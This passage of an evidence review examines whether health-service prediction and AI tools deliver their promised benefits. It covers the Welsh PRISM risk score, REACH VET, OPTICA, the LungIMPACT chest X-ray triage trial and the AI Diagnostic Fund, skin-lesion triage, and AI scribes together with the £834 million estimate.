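Practices were also supposed to get better access to community teams of nurses, therapists and other staff, but this never happened. That could well explain why admissions did not fall, though not why they rose. Some other change during the trial may have raised the use of care among all patients, and the adjustment for trends may not have fully removed its effect. This would fit the spread of costs across the risk groups, but nobody has shown that it happened.

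Wales halted its planned rollout after the trial. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, estimated that this saved £220 million a year, which is too high if PRISM did not cause all of the rise. England had introduced a similar scheme without a trial. Its health service committed £480 million to the scheme between 2014 and 2017, and more than 95% of practices joined, but the planned national evaluation did not take place.

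Kingston and colleagues' protocol describes a follow-up study, PRISMATIC 2, which compares admissions before and after about 205 English areas approved such tools. It also checks whether the patients GPs sent to hospital were less ill after the tools arrived, which would suggest that GPs had lowered their threshold for sending them. The study was due to end in July 2025, but PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* still lists its outputs as "to follow".

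### Does extra care help the people on the list?

*Promising algorithms to perilous applications*, a 2024 systematic review by Oddy, Zhang and colleagues, covers 51 studies of 28 models that predict how much healthcare people will use. The studies came from several countries, including the UK. A third of the reports on real-world use showed some benefit, but in most, the use of care stayed the same or rose. The models were about as accurate in new settings as in their original ones, so inaccurate prediction is unlikely to be the main problem.

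The studies have weaknesses that could hide a benefit or make one appear where there is none. Kingston and colleagues note that most comparative studies used a score to pick patients in both groups, so they tested the extra care rather than the score. Most also followed patients for less than a year, whereas one American study found that admissions fell gradually. Golinelli, Pecoraro and colleagues (2025), in *Population risk stratification tools and interventions for chronic disease management*, also call for better studies of long-term benefits.

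The extra care itself has a poor record. Snooks and colleagues cite a review of 36 case management programmes that found no reduction in the use of services and a small gain in patients' satisfaction. A 2026 study, *Effectiveness of Multidisciplinary “Case Management” Approaches to the Management of Patients*, looked at people who often call emergency ambulances. Over six months, 67.5% of the 550 people with case management had an emergency admission, compared with 66.7% of the 633 without. A smaller share of those with case management died (10.5% against 14.1%), but after adjustment the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger study would be needed to find out whether it is real, and if so, it matters far more than the admissions.

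### Veterans at risk of suicide

The US Veterans Health Administration, a public health system, links high risk scores to a specific action. Its REACH VET programme runs a model every month to predict each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. It flags the top 0.1%, or about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* reports that a named contact at each site receives the list, and a clinician gets in touch with every veteran on it and reviews their treatment plan. Because the model flags a fixed share of patients, managers know roughly how many veterans their staff will have to contact.

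McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 people. They used a triple-differences analysis, which adds a comparison to difference-in-differences to remove another source of bias. They measured use of care and written suicide safety plans, as well as suicide attempts and deaths. Non-fatal attempts fell, but the programme was not detectably associated with suicide deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, note that the analysis of deaths covered only six months.

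The evaluators work for the department that runs the programme, and they did not randomise anyone. The fall in attempts is still plausible, because closer contact gives staff more chances to hear about attempts, which would tend to raise the recorded number.

The model's accuracy helps explain the result for deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that only 0.05% of flagged patients died by suicide, and that the model missed 98.1% of the suicide deaths. About 200 of the system's patients died by suicide each month in 2021, so a month's list would have included about four of them. If the calls had saved all four, suicides that month would have fallen by 2%. A buyer can do this calculation before choosing an outcome. For REACH VET, it shows that total suicide deaths would be a poor primary outcome and that attempts among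 flagged patients would be a better one.

### OPTICA, a tool that organises information

The Optimised Patient Tracking and Intelligent Choices Application (OPTICA) helps English hospitals discharge patients. NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* describes reports on beds and lists of patients with the tasks that must be completed before they can leave. None of these functions involves prediction. OPTICA shows staff, for example, that a man on a ward is fit to leave and is waiting for a home care package. Like a risk score, this information can help only if somebody acts on it.

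OPTICA is part of the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies. In its answers to questions about OPTICA, Cambridge University Hospitals, an NHS trust, says it did not need a local business case because NHS England had bought and funded the platform nationally. The trust's own checks covered data protection, clinical safety and readiness, so the process did not require it to state how many days of delay OPTICA should save.

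NHS England's website attributes a 14.9% fall in average delay days among patients who stay more than seven days to the tool. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* reports a 37% fall for long-stay patients at South Tyneside and Sunderland, a trust that adopted the tool early. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons within the same trusts.

In July 2026 the Health Foundation released an analysis that compared trusts using OPTICA with trusts that were not. In a letter to the statistics regulator, its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, reported no meaningful difference in delayed discharges between the two groups. Performance at the OPTICA trusts had been improving gradually before they adopted the tool and continued to improve at about the same rate afterwards, though it became markedly worse at South Tyneside and Sunderland.

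The first two findings are compatible with NHS England's national figure, because a before-and-after comparison also counts any improvement that was already under way. The UK Statistics Authority (2026), in a reply to a freedom of information request, lists other differences between the analyses. NHS England looked only at stays of more than seven days and counted delay days, whereas the Health Foundation included all patients and measured occupied beds. NHS England's focus on long stays is reasonable, since OPTICA is meant for them and including short stays could dilute its effect. But if OPTICA gets some patients home on day six, they drop out of NHS England's figures, and the average then describes a different, probably sicker, group.

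The Health Foundation's "descriptive analysis" can show that hospitals with OPTICA did no better than hospitals without it, which is enough to reject the 14.9% as proof of benefit. It doesn't rule out an effect, because the trusts that adopted the tool may have faced pressures that would otherwise have made their delays worse. Dixon similarly accepts that staff may value the tool and that it may have other benefits.

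After an inquiry, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) recorded that NHS England would label such figures as before-and-after comparisons that cannot establish cause and effect. NHS England has also commissioned an independent evaluation, with OPTICA among its first priorities. Under Imperial College London's draft *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), the evaluators will set the outcomes, comparators and definition of high use before the analysis starts. They will track each trust over time, compare it with trusts that lack the tool where the data allow, and count readmissions in case patients go home too early.

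Their final report is due in April 2029, more than five years after Palantir won the contract. According to the strategy, random allocation is "neither feasible nor appropriate" for a platform already in use. But trusts joined at different dates, so NHS England could have randomised the order at the start, as the Welsh researchers did.

### Writing the action into the specification

Suppose an area with 100,000 patients wants to buy a risk score. At the Welsh rates, the 500 people in its top 0.5% would have about 1,740 emergency admissions a year. The staff figures below are invented.

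The specification should first state what happens to a person on the list. For example, a nurse visits within two weeks, reviews the medicines, agrees a plan for bad days and then calls every month. If one nurse can do this for 50 people, a list of 500 needs ten nurses. An area that can hire only four should cut the list to 200, because a longer list would create a duty it cannot meet.

Ten nurses at £60,000 each cost £600,000 a year. The English figures for 2012–13 that Snooks and colleagues cite work out at roughly £2,360 per emergency admission, so the nurses would have to prevent about 254 admissions, or 15% of the group's total, to cover their cost. Case management has rarely achieved a reduction close to that size. The area should therefore ask for evidence about the visits before it compares suppliers' accuracy figures, and it may decide to spend the money on something else.

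If the area goes ahead, the primary outcome could be emergency admissions per person over twelve months, on the ordinary scale, among everyone whose score is above the threshold on a fixed date. The area also needs a comparison group, because people often reach the top of the list after an unusually bad year, and many would have fewer admissions the next year without any help. Practices could join in random order, with scores hidden from staff at practices still waiting, as in the Saudi sepsis trial. This would measure the combined effect of the score and the visits, which is what the area is paying for.

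Nurses who spend more time on prioritised patients may have less for everyone else. Kingston and colleagues mention a study in which the risk of admission fell for prioritised patients but not for others. A harm limit could cover people not on the list, with a review if their emergency admissions rise by more than 3% compared with those in the waiting practices.

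## Do AI triage tools get patients seen sooner?

Triage tools sort patients who are already in a queue, whereas risk scores identify people who have not asked for help and must then be offered it. In the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-ray software, moving urgent patients to the front of the queue led to faster reports but not to earlier CT scans or diagnoses. About three months after the result came out, the government decided to pay for chest X-ray AI in every NHS trust in England.

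### What the LungIMPACT team planned and what it got

The team registered the trial in March 2023, more than four months before the first patient could join. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to* (2023), lists two primary outcomes and a data source for each. Time to diagnosis would come from the national cancer waiting times database, and time to CT scan from the hospitals' radiology systems. Woznitza and colleagues reported the same two outcomes three years later.

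The entry also gives a target of 150,000 X-rays from eight trusts, but only five trusts supplied data. The team extended recruitment from April to December 2024 and collected 97,731 X-rays, 65% of the target. It excluded 4,405 of them because of data problems or failed randomisation, which left 93,326.

The shortfall mattered little, because the precision of the main result depends on the number of cancers. The team needed about 530 to detect a ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis, and it found 558. The ISRCTN entry gives no reason for the higher target. The number of cancers is hard to predict. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* cites a cancer rate of 1.4% among X-rays that GPs request, but the trial found 0.6%. A team relying on the 1.4% figure would have stopped at about 38,000 X-rays, with fewer than half the cancers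 it needed.

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study of staff and suppliers, describes the random allocation of the alerts that put abnormal X-rays at the top of the radiologists' list. Each fortnight, the alerts were on for five weekdays and off for the other five.

| Median time from chest X-ray to | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
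| Fast-tracked CT scan for suspected cancer | 6 days | 7 days |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Any CT scan (primary outcome) | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis (primary outcome) | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Chance could easily explain every difference below the first row of the table. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter with the alerts to 16% longer. The team hoped for a ten-day reduction from 46 days, or 22%, which the trial more or less rules out, but it does not rule out a smaller reduction of a few days.

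Interim results that Woznitza presented at a radiology conference in late 2024 had suggested that the alerts shortened waits. Carey, in *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*, reported a median wait for a CT scan of 27 days with the alerts and 32 without, and called the difference significant. The difference disappeared in the final analysis. The interim figures covered 2,750 CT scans from about 69,000 X-rays, and the final figures covered 13,347 scans from 93,000, so most of the scans were probably not yet in the data. A hospital that judged its own pilot at that point would have declared success on a primary outcome.

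At the time of that talk, Leicester's hospitals had contributed 46% of the X-rays. The comparison is still fair because each trust had days with and without alerts, but it reflects Leicester's waiting lists more than any other trust's.

### Why the gain stopped at reporting

Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so the trial could not have detected the difference even if patients' waits had fallen by the full thirteen hours. The alerts could cut ten days only if faster reports also led to another change, such as a CT scan before the patient went home.

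The trial's investigators hoped that AI triage would get patients seen sooner. According to the ISRCTN entry, patients on alert days might be asked to wait while staff checked the X-ray, and might have a CT scan the same day "if possible". UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, counted only 172 same-day CT scans after more than 93,000 X-rays, and 477 within 72 hours, the NHS lung cancer pathway's limit after a suspicious X-ray.

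When a report takes 34 hours, the patient is at home by the time it arrives. Someone has to contact them, book a scan, find a clinic appointment and put the case on the agenda of a specialists' meeting. Each step has its own queue, and some happen only on fixed days. If the specialists meet once a week, a report that comes 13 hours earlier helps only the patients who would otherwise have just missed the meeting, or about one in 13 (13 of 168 hours). Only their wait gets shorter, by a week, so the median wait does not change.

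UCLH's account of the trial recommends that an AI alert automatically start the CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves. Same-day reports and scans halved the time to diagnosis in Woznitza's earlier study, but a trust that copied it would mostly be buying scanner slots and staff, which it could do without the software.

AI alerts can also make patients who aren't flagged wait longer. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting and radiologists report 20 a day, so the average wait is two and a half days. If the software moves 20 of them to the front, those wait half a day on average and the other 80 wait an average of three days, so the overall average doesn't change. In LungIMPACT, the software did not flag 55 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. On days when the alerts were in use, their X-rays would have gone behind the flagged ones.

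### Could the software help as a second reader?

An AI tool can also prompt a radiologist to look again at a faint shadow. LungIMPACT did not test that effect, because radiologists could see the software's marks in both groups. Its negative result applies only to using the software to reorder the reading list. A trust that wants the software as a second reader needs other evidence, though some of the trial's data give clues.

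In 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist's report did not. UCLH reports that their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. If radiologists had acted on the marks, some of these patients might have been diagnosed two months sooner, but others would not, because a cancer that is hard to see on an X-ray may also be slow to diagnose by other means.

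But the radiologists had the marks available and still reported no abnormality, perhaps partly because they had learned to expect false alarms. The software and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, and when experts reviewed the disagreements, they found something that needed action in 24%. At two minutes each, those reviews would take about 940 hours. A trust that buys a second reader needs to decide who settles the disagreements and include that person's time in the price.

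A proper test would randomise whether the radiologist sees the software's marks, as the EDITH trial does in breast screening. The primary outcome could be the share of lung cancers that the first report misses. X-rays fail to show about one lung cancer in five. To detect a fall in missed cancers from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 cancers in each group, or 300,000 X-rays in total at LungIMPACT's cancer rate. That is far too many for one trust, but the NHS in England takes more than seven million chest X-rays a year and would reach that number in a few weeks. The trial would also have to count the extra CT scans that the software prompted in healthy people.

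### What the AI Diagnostic Fund bought

NHS England announced the AI Diagnostic Fund in June 2023, before the LungIMPACT trial had recruited anyone and three months before NICE asked for more research. The fund gave £21 million to 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, an average of about £320,000 each, to install AI for chest X-rays and chest CT scans.

According to Ramsay and colleagues, the fund was meant to make diagnosis more efficient and reduce backlogs in the short term, and to cut waiting times and staff workload later on. Greater Manchester's cancer alliance set pilot objectives for chest X-ray AI that include faster reporting, both for all patients and for those with suspicious X-rays (GM Cancer, 2024). In Scotland, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes a hope that the software used in LungIMPACT, which can read an X-ray within 30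 seconds, would help patients get a CT scan within 72 hours. A trust could meet the Manchester reporting objectives, but not the Scottish aim, while patients still waited as long as before.

Groups of neighbouring trusts, called imaging networks, ran the purchasing. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) covers ten of these networks. It is the first phase of an independent evaluation by RSET, the team that published the logic model for scribes. The networks gave 40% to 80% of the marks for quality and 20% to 50% for price. Sixteen suppliers bid, and the ten networks chose only two of them. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and several complained that the paperwork was too long and technical. Interviewees thought it would have helped to see the products running on their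 own imaging systems.

NHS England's timetable was unrealistic. It expected contracts by November 2023 and live use from December. In the three networks the researchers followed most closely, trusts signed between March and September 2024. Losing bidders caused part of the delay, since every network had to answer their queries and some faced legal challenges. Hospitals also had to connect the software to their imaging systems, write hazard logs and train staff, often without a project manager. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and by June 2025, 43 were.

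NHS England rightly required every trust to submit baseline figures before go-live and to report the same measures three, six and twelve months afterwards, a step many buyers neglect. Eight of 11 networks had supplied a baseline when Ramsay and colleagues checked. Staff found the work hard because they had to extract data from several systems at short notice and with little guidance. The delays also left some baselines out of date. A trust that collected its figures in early 2024 and went live in January 2025 would be comparing periods a year or more apart.

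The plan left out a comparator, although 58 acute trusts outside the fund could have supplied one. Trusts could also measure the reporting step more easily than anything later, because hospitals do not consistently link X-ray records to cancer treatment records. In *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), RSET set out to fill some of these gaps, using in-depth data from three trusts and comparison figures from services without the software.

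### What the evaluators found

RSET published its second phase in March 2026, a week before LungIMPACT. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), written by three of the researchers, summarises the results. Where the researchers could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Hospitals were also more likely to report images of suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent images. This difference is weaker evidence for the software than it sounds, because a radiographer who flags worrying X-rays by hand would produce the same pattern.

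The number of people followed up after the report rose at some trusts once they had the software and fell at others, and the researchers could not say why. Outcomes were better at trusts without major CT capacity problems, which fits Woznitza's explanation for the LungIMPACT result.

The economic analysis found the software cost-effective because costs were lower and patients' health was better with AI. However, the researchers call the health gain negligible and estimated it from a before-and-after comparison. They also found gaps in the records of installation costs. A business case that quoted only "cost-effective" would be correct but would mislead a finance director by omitting these limitations.

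Staff liked the tools, mostly as reassurance and as a check on their own reading. This benefit could justify part of the price if the trust names it as an aim beforehand and asks staff the same questions before and after introducing the tools.

Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who led the quantitative work, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' effects. NHS England had apparently not considered this when it chose which sites to fund. It could have funded only sites that could link X-rays to cancer diagnoses, or paid for an analyst in each network. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

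### Every trust by 2029

In June 2026 the government announced a further £20 million to extend the software to all English trusts by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" and cites early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. It does not mention LungIMPACT. Newswav's *£20m artificial intelligence tech ‘will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions’* adds that the figures come from 25 trusts.

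Rob Dale, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, gave a fuller account in Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article that the consultancy KPMG wrote about its own podcast. He said turnaround fell from about eight days to four for abnormal cases, and from five days to four for all cases. Dale credits the decision to define these measures early. That is fair, but the measures cover only reporting, which is also the one step that LungIMPACT found to be faster.

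| | LungIMPACT | The fund's early data |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers or trusts measured | Days from X-ray to CT scan and to diagnosis | Days until the radiologist's report |
| Result | 53 against 53, and 44 against 46 | 4 against 8 for abnormal cases, 4 against 5 for all |
| Comparator | The same trusts on randomly chosen days | Apparently the same trusts before the software |
| Did radiologists in the comparison have AI? | Yes, but without the alerts | No |
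| Size | 93,326 X-rays at five trusts | 25 trusts |

The two results are compatible. The fund's trusts may have had more to gain because their abnormal X-rays had been waiting eight days for a report, compared with two days for LungIMPACT's X-rays. A four-day reduction would shorten a 46-day wait for a diagnosis by about 9%, and the trial could not rule out an effect of that size. If specialists meet weekly, a report four days earlier would let them discuss more than half of patients a week sooner. Because the trusts had no AI before, their figures also include any effect of the software as a second reader.

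The early data cannot show that the software caused the improvement. A trust that has just received national money and attention for its chest X-rays may also send more of them to outside reporting companies, or clear its backlog in time for go-live. It is also unclear from the published accounts how trusts identified abnormal cases before they had the software. If "abnormal" meant a radiologist's verdict before go-live and a software flag afterwards, the eight-day and four-day figures cover different kinds of patients.

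After go-live, abnormal cases and all cases both took four days on average, so the software was not getting abnormal X-rays reported any sooner than the rest. The effect on the other X-rays depends on how common abnormal cases were. If a quarter of X-rays were abnormal, the others took four days both before and after go-live. If 40% were abnormal, the others went from three days to four. The published figures are rounded and may not be simple averages, so these calculations are not a finding. NHS England could resolve the question by adding one column to the spreadsheet.

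The UK government also says that more than four million patients have had a faster diagnosis or all-clear. That is probably the number of people whose X-rays the software has read, since nobody can know how long each would otherwise have waited.

A better argument for the rollout is that the rest of the pathway is changing. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026), the NHS added 125 CT and MRI scanners between March 2024 and March 2026, most of them in community diagnostic centres. LungIMPACT finished recruiting in December 2024. If waits for CT cancelled out any time the AI saved then, they might not now, at least in areas with spare slots. Michelle Mitchell, chief executive of Cancer Research UK, welcomed the June announcement but warned that the tools can speed up diagnosis only with enough staff and capacity.

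About 60 acute trusts still lack the software and will get it over three years. NHS England could randomise the order in which they get it, to test whether it shortens time to diagnosis. Detecting a four-day gain would take about 3,300 cancers, roughly six times as many as detecting a ten-day gain. LungIMPACT found about 112 cancers per trust, so 30 trusts would supply enough in the time LungIMPACT took. All 60 would supply twice as many, which leaves some room for differences between trusts. The diagnosis dates are already in the national database that LungIMPACT used. A trust that does not want to wait for the results could ask its supplier to leave the prioritisation function switched off, as Woznitza and colleagues advise, and judge the purchase on second reading alone.

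### Emergency calls

Copenhagen's public emergency service tested triage software that monitored calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected arrests. For each flagged call, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that chance could explain. The software had been better than dispatchers at spotting arrests when the two were tested separately, but its advantage mostly disappeared when dispatchers used it. Fewer than one in five of its alerts were correct, which may have made dispatchers slow to trust it. Experienced dispatchers had also already recognised most of the arrests.

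The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of seven. Recognising seven more arrests in every 100 would be worthwhile, so the trial did not prove the software useless. It showed that a buyer cannot predict the benefit from the software's accuracy alone, even when the next step is telling the caller to start chest compressions, which needs no appointment.

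### Requests to GPs and referrals to hospitals

The NHS AI in Health and Care Award also supported eHub, which sorts the online forms that patients send to GP practices, and RITA (Referral Intelligence and Triage Automation), which sorts the letters that GPs send to hospital clinics. More such tools are likely. *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane, 2026) reports plans for a major rollout of AI across the health service to cut waiting times. The government's 2025 health plan for England also promised a service in the NHS App that would advise patients and direct them to the right place.

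The time that matters to a patient runs from sending a request to the contact with a clinician that deals with the problem, so an evaluation of a GP request tool should not rely on how quickly the software sorts the forms. If the tool sends someone with a persistent cough to a pharmacist, who sends them back to the GP, the patient gets a quick first contact but waits longer for the one that helps. A practice could therefore choose the time to that helpful contact as its primary outcome, and count how many patients send another request about the same problem within two weeks.

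Rare errors are the main harm, and a single practice will struggle to detect them. Suppose a group of practices receives 1,000 requests a week, ten of which need attention the same day. A tool that recognises 95% of those will miss about one every two weeks. After three months there would be about six or seven misses, too few to tell whether the tool catches 95% or 90%. Before introducing the tool, the practices could test it on a large set of old requests that two GPs have already graded. Once it is in use, a GP could read a random sample of the requests it marks as routine.

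Sorting hospital referrals faster saves patients little time, because a consultant may read the letter within three days but the patient may then wait months for the clinic. A tool could save more time by sending each patient to the right clinic the first time. In a hypothetical department with a 12-week wait, 10% of patients arrive at the wrong clinic and have to start again. If software halves that share, one patient in 20 saves 12 weeks, and the rest save nothing unless the hospital reuses the appointments that would have been wasted. The hospital should write down which clinic's wait it will shorten with those appointments, since otherwise the saving won't show in its waiting times.

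### Skin lesions

DERM, the skin-lesion software from Skin Analytics, can take patients out of the queue, unlike the chest X-ray alerts. If the local service uses it without a clinician's check, a patient whose lesion it classifies as harmless may not need to see a dermatologist. When NICE recommended DERM for conditional use in 2025, it thought the software might roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that dermatologists see.

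Software that discharges some patients could shorten the wait for everyone who remains. Suppose a hospital receives 100 urgent skin referrals a week, can see 90 and has a backlog of 200 patients, which grows by ten a week. If the software discharges 30 a week, the hospital has 70 left to see and 20 spare appointments, so it clears the backlog in ten weeks. If the software only sorted the 100 patients by urgency, the backlog would keep growing.

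The benefit depends on the 30 discharged patients staying away. Some will go back to their GP because the mole still worries them, and GPs may refer more patients once they know the photographs are quick. A trust should therefore measure the median wait among patients a dermatologist sees, and how many of those the software discharged come back within six months. It should also compare its number of referrals with that of a neighbouring hospital that does not use the software.

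Removing people from a queue also creates a harm that reordering does not. If the chest X-ray software wrongly ranks a patient low, a radiologist still reports the X-ray later, but a patient with a melanoma whom DERM wrongly discharges may get no further assessment. If 5% of the hospital's 5,200 yearly referrals have skin cancer and the software catches 97% of them, it will discharge about eight people with cancer in a year. Dermatologists also miss cancers, so the harm limit should be set by comparison with their miss rate. The hospital can count the cancers missed by the software or by dermatologists only if it searches the cancer registry for everyone it sent home.

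## Do AI scribes deliver the benefits they were bought for?

AI scribes save clinicians time on notes. In the largest comparison and in a randomised trial, they saved about 15 to 20 minutes in an eight-hour day. Clinicians also tend to feel less exhausted. There is much less evidence that clinicians use the saved time to offer more appointments or that they work less in the evening, and evaluators have mostly asked users about errors instead of counting them. The best-known NHS figure, a benefit of £834 million a year, is based on 24 clinicians in one London emergency department.

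### The London evaluation

Great Ormond Street Hospital led the study behind that figure, with sponsorship from NHS England. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a scribe from the British company Tortus, which the hospital had worked with since 2023. Clinicians used it between May 2024 and April 2025 at nine NHS sites, including hospitals, a GP practice, a mental health service and the London Ambulance Service. (The nine count the GP practice twice, because it took part in two stages.)

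At five core sites, an observer sat in the consulting room and recorded in an app whether the clinician was talking to the patient, typing or reading the screen. Each clinician had about ten consultations without the scribe and then about ten with it. The study had no control group, but the team locked the software version at each site so that updates could not affect the before-and-after comparison.

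The team also wrote down four hypotheses: clinicians would spend a larger share of the consultation with the patient, consultations would get shorter, and both clinicians and patients would have a better experience. It calculated that it needed 89 clinicians to detect a 10% difference in the share of the consultation spent with the patient, and it analysed data from 104.

News reports combined more than 17,000 patient encounters with 23.5% more direct interaction with patients, but the two numbers come from different data. The encounter figure is the total of all uses of the scribe, and ten clinicians at one GP practice account for 7,727 of the 17,452. The 23.5% figure comes from 2,095 observed consultations, about half of them without the scribe.

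The 23.5% is also easy to misread. The median share of the consultation spent directly on the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, which is 16.5 percentage points, or nearly 24% in relative terms. Over the same period the median consultation shortened from 18.4 minutes to 16.9. Multiplying these medians gives a rough idea of the minutes:

without the scribe: 18.4 × 0.700 = 12.9 minutes with the patient

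with the scribe: 16.9 × 0.865 = 14.6 minutes with the patient

Patients got about 1.7 more minutes of attention, a rise of about 13%. Clinicians cut about three minutes of typing and reading, gave a little over half of that time to the patient, and used the rest to shorten the consultation.

The change is too large to be explained by chance, but the analysis counted only the time while the patient was in the room. If a doctor stops typing during the consultation and corrects the draft afterwards, some of the work has moved to a period that wasn't timed. In the survey, clinicians said they finished more of their notes by the end of the clinic, so the work probably did shrink, though there was little change for letters.

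The clinicians volunteered, and the main analysis left out 16 of the 120 who signed up at the core sites because they had too few observed consultations or departed from the protocol. If some of those 16 stopped using the scribe because they disliked it, the average looks better than it should. At one of the earliest sites, 86% of clinicians gave the scribe a rating that counts as negative.

Patients' experience did not change significantly, but the study could easily have missed a small improvement because ratings were already high without the scribe. Also, only about a third of patients and carers answered the first survey, and a quarter answered the second.

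The earlier stages of the same programme show why a buyer should not rely on simulations. The scribe shortened consultations by 26% when actors played the patients, did not shorten them in the first real clinics, and shortened them by 8% in the final study. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, found that documentation time fell by 69% but consultations were not significantly shorter.

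### Where the £834 million comes from

One of the nine sites was the emergency department at St George's Hospital. Its managers had chosen three measures: patients seen per shift, time to write the first note, and time until a patient was ready to move on. All three improved after 24 clinicians began to use the scribe. Great Ormond Street then commissioned York Health Economics Consortium to put a monetary value on the first two improvements. Recalculating from the published inputs gives almost exactly the same results.

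| Step | Time saved on notes | Additional patients |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per clinician per shift | 6 minutes for each of about 8 patients, or 47 minutes | 13.4% more than about 8 patients, reduced by a fifth, or 0.84 |
| Price | £93 per hour of a doctor's time | £323 per patient, the average cost of an attendance |
| Value per shift | £73 | £271 |
| Value per year, for 11,055 doctors working 220 shifts each | £177 million | £659 million |

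York listed the two annual values separately. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reported that the scribe could "unlock" £834 million a year, which is the sum of the two with the decimals dropped. The sum counts the same minutes twice. If a doctor uses the 47 minutes to see another patient, the £271 already includes the value of those minutes. If the doctor uses them to go home on time, there is no additional patient.

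That leaves £659 million at most, and the price attached to each patient is doubtful too. The £323 is what an average attendance costs the NHS, including nurses and tests. A hospital that sees one more patient spends more, and under a block payment it receives no extra money. Emergency departments also cannot choose to have more patients. If doctors work faster, patients already in the waiting room wait less, but York's calculation does not include that benefit.

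The 13.4% is higher than the time saving can explain. A doctor who sees eight patients in an eight-hour shift spends an hour on each. Saving six minutes per patient would make room for 8.9 patients, or 11% more, if the doctor spent every saved minute on patients. Doctors look after several patients at once, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests something else contributed, such as busier shifts or simpler cases in the second period. York cut the figure by a fifth, which brings it down to a plausible level, but did so because staff would not reuse all the saved time.

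At the London Ambulance Service, another of the nine sites, faster work at the scene did not lead to more patients per shift. Crews who used the scribe spent 41 minutes at the scene instead of 44 with patients they took to hospital, but they then took a minute longer to become available again, and the number of patients per shift fell by 0.7%. Only seven clinicians took part, so this result is as uncertain as the one from St George's.

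York also made an error in its headline figure of 9,259 additional attendances a day, which it calculated as if all 11,055 doctors worked every day of the year. At 220 shifts each, the figure is about 5,600 a day. The annual values in the table use 220 shifts, so the error doesn't affect them.

The largest assumption is that every emergency doctor in England would use the scribe for every patient and save as much time as 24 volunteers. A larger study at Stanford's hospital, which belongs to a private university, suggests otherwise. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,344 visits to its emergency department. After adjustment for age, urgency and other factors, doctors spent 73 seconds less on notes during the shift when they used the scribe, a fall of 28%, but nine seconds more after the shift.

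The Stanford doctors chose patient by patient whether to use the scribe, and tended to use it for younger and less ill people. Preiksaitis and colleagues checked whether these cases were easier by comparing the time spent on tasks the scribe does not affect, such as entering orders. That time hardly differed with and without the scribe, which makes the 73 seconds more credible.

The two hospitals measured time differently. Stanford's log stops counting after five seconds without activity, and it recorded about four minutes per patient without the scribe, compared with 12 at St George's, so percentages are a fairer comparison than minutes. Putting Stanford's 28% into York's formula in place of 51.7% reduces the £177 million to about £96 million. Stanford's doctors used the scribe for 18% of patients, and at that rate of use the figure would fall to about £17 million. None of this is cash,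 and York's inputs do not include the price of the software.

York warned that one hospital and a small number of clinicians might not represent the country. A trust that reads only the headline will miss this warning. It would do better to put its own minutes, rate of use and licence fee into the same formula.

### Two randomised trials

The two randomised trials published in late 2025 both took place in public hospital systems linked to American state universities, not in the NHS. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to neither. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025. The primary outcome was the change in time spent writing each note, taken from the record system's log.

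| | Microsoft DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time per note, compared with no scribe | −1.7% | −9.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | −9.4% to +5.9% | −17.2% to −1.8% |

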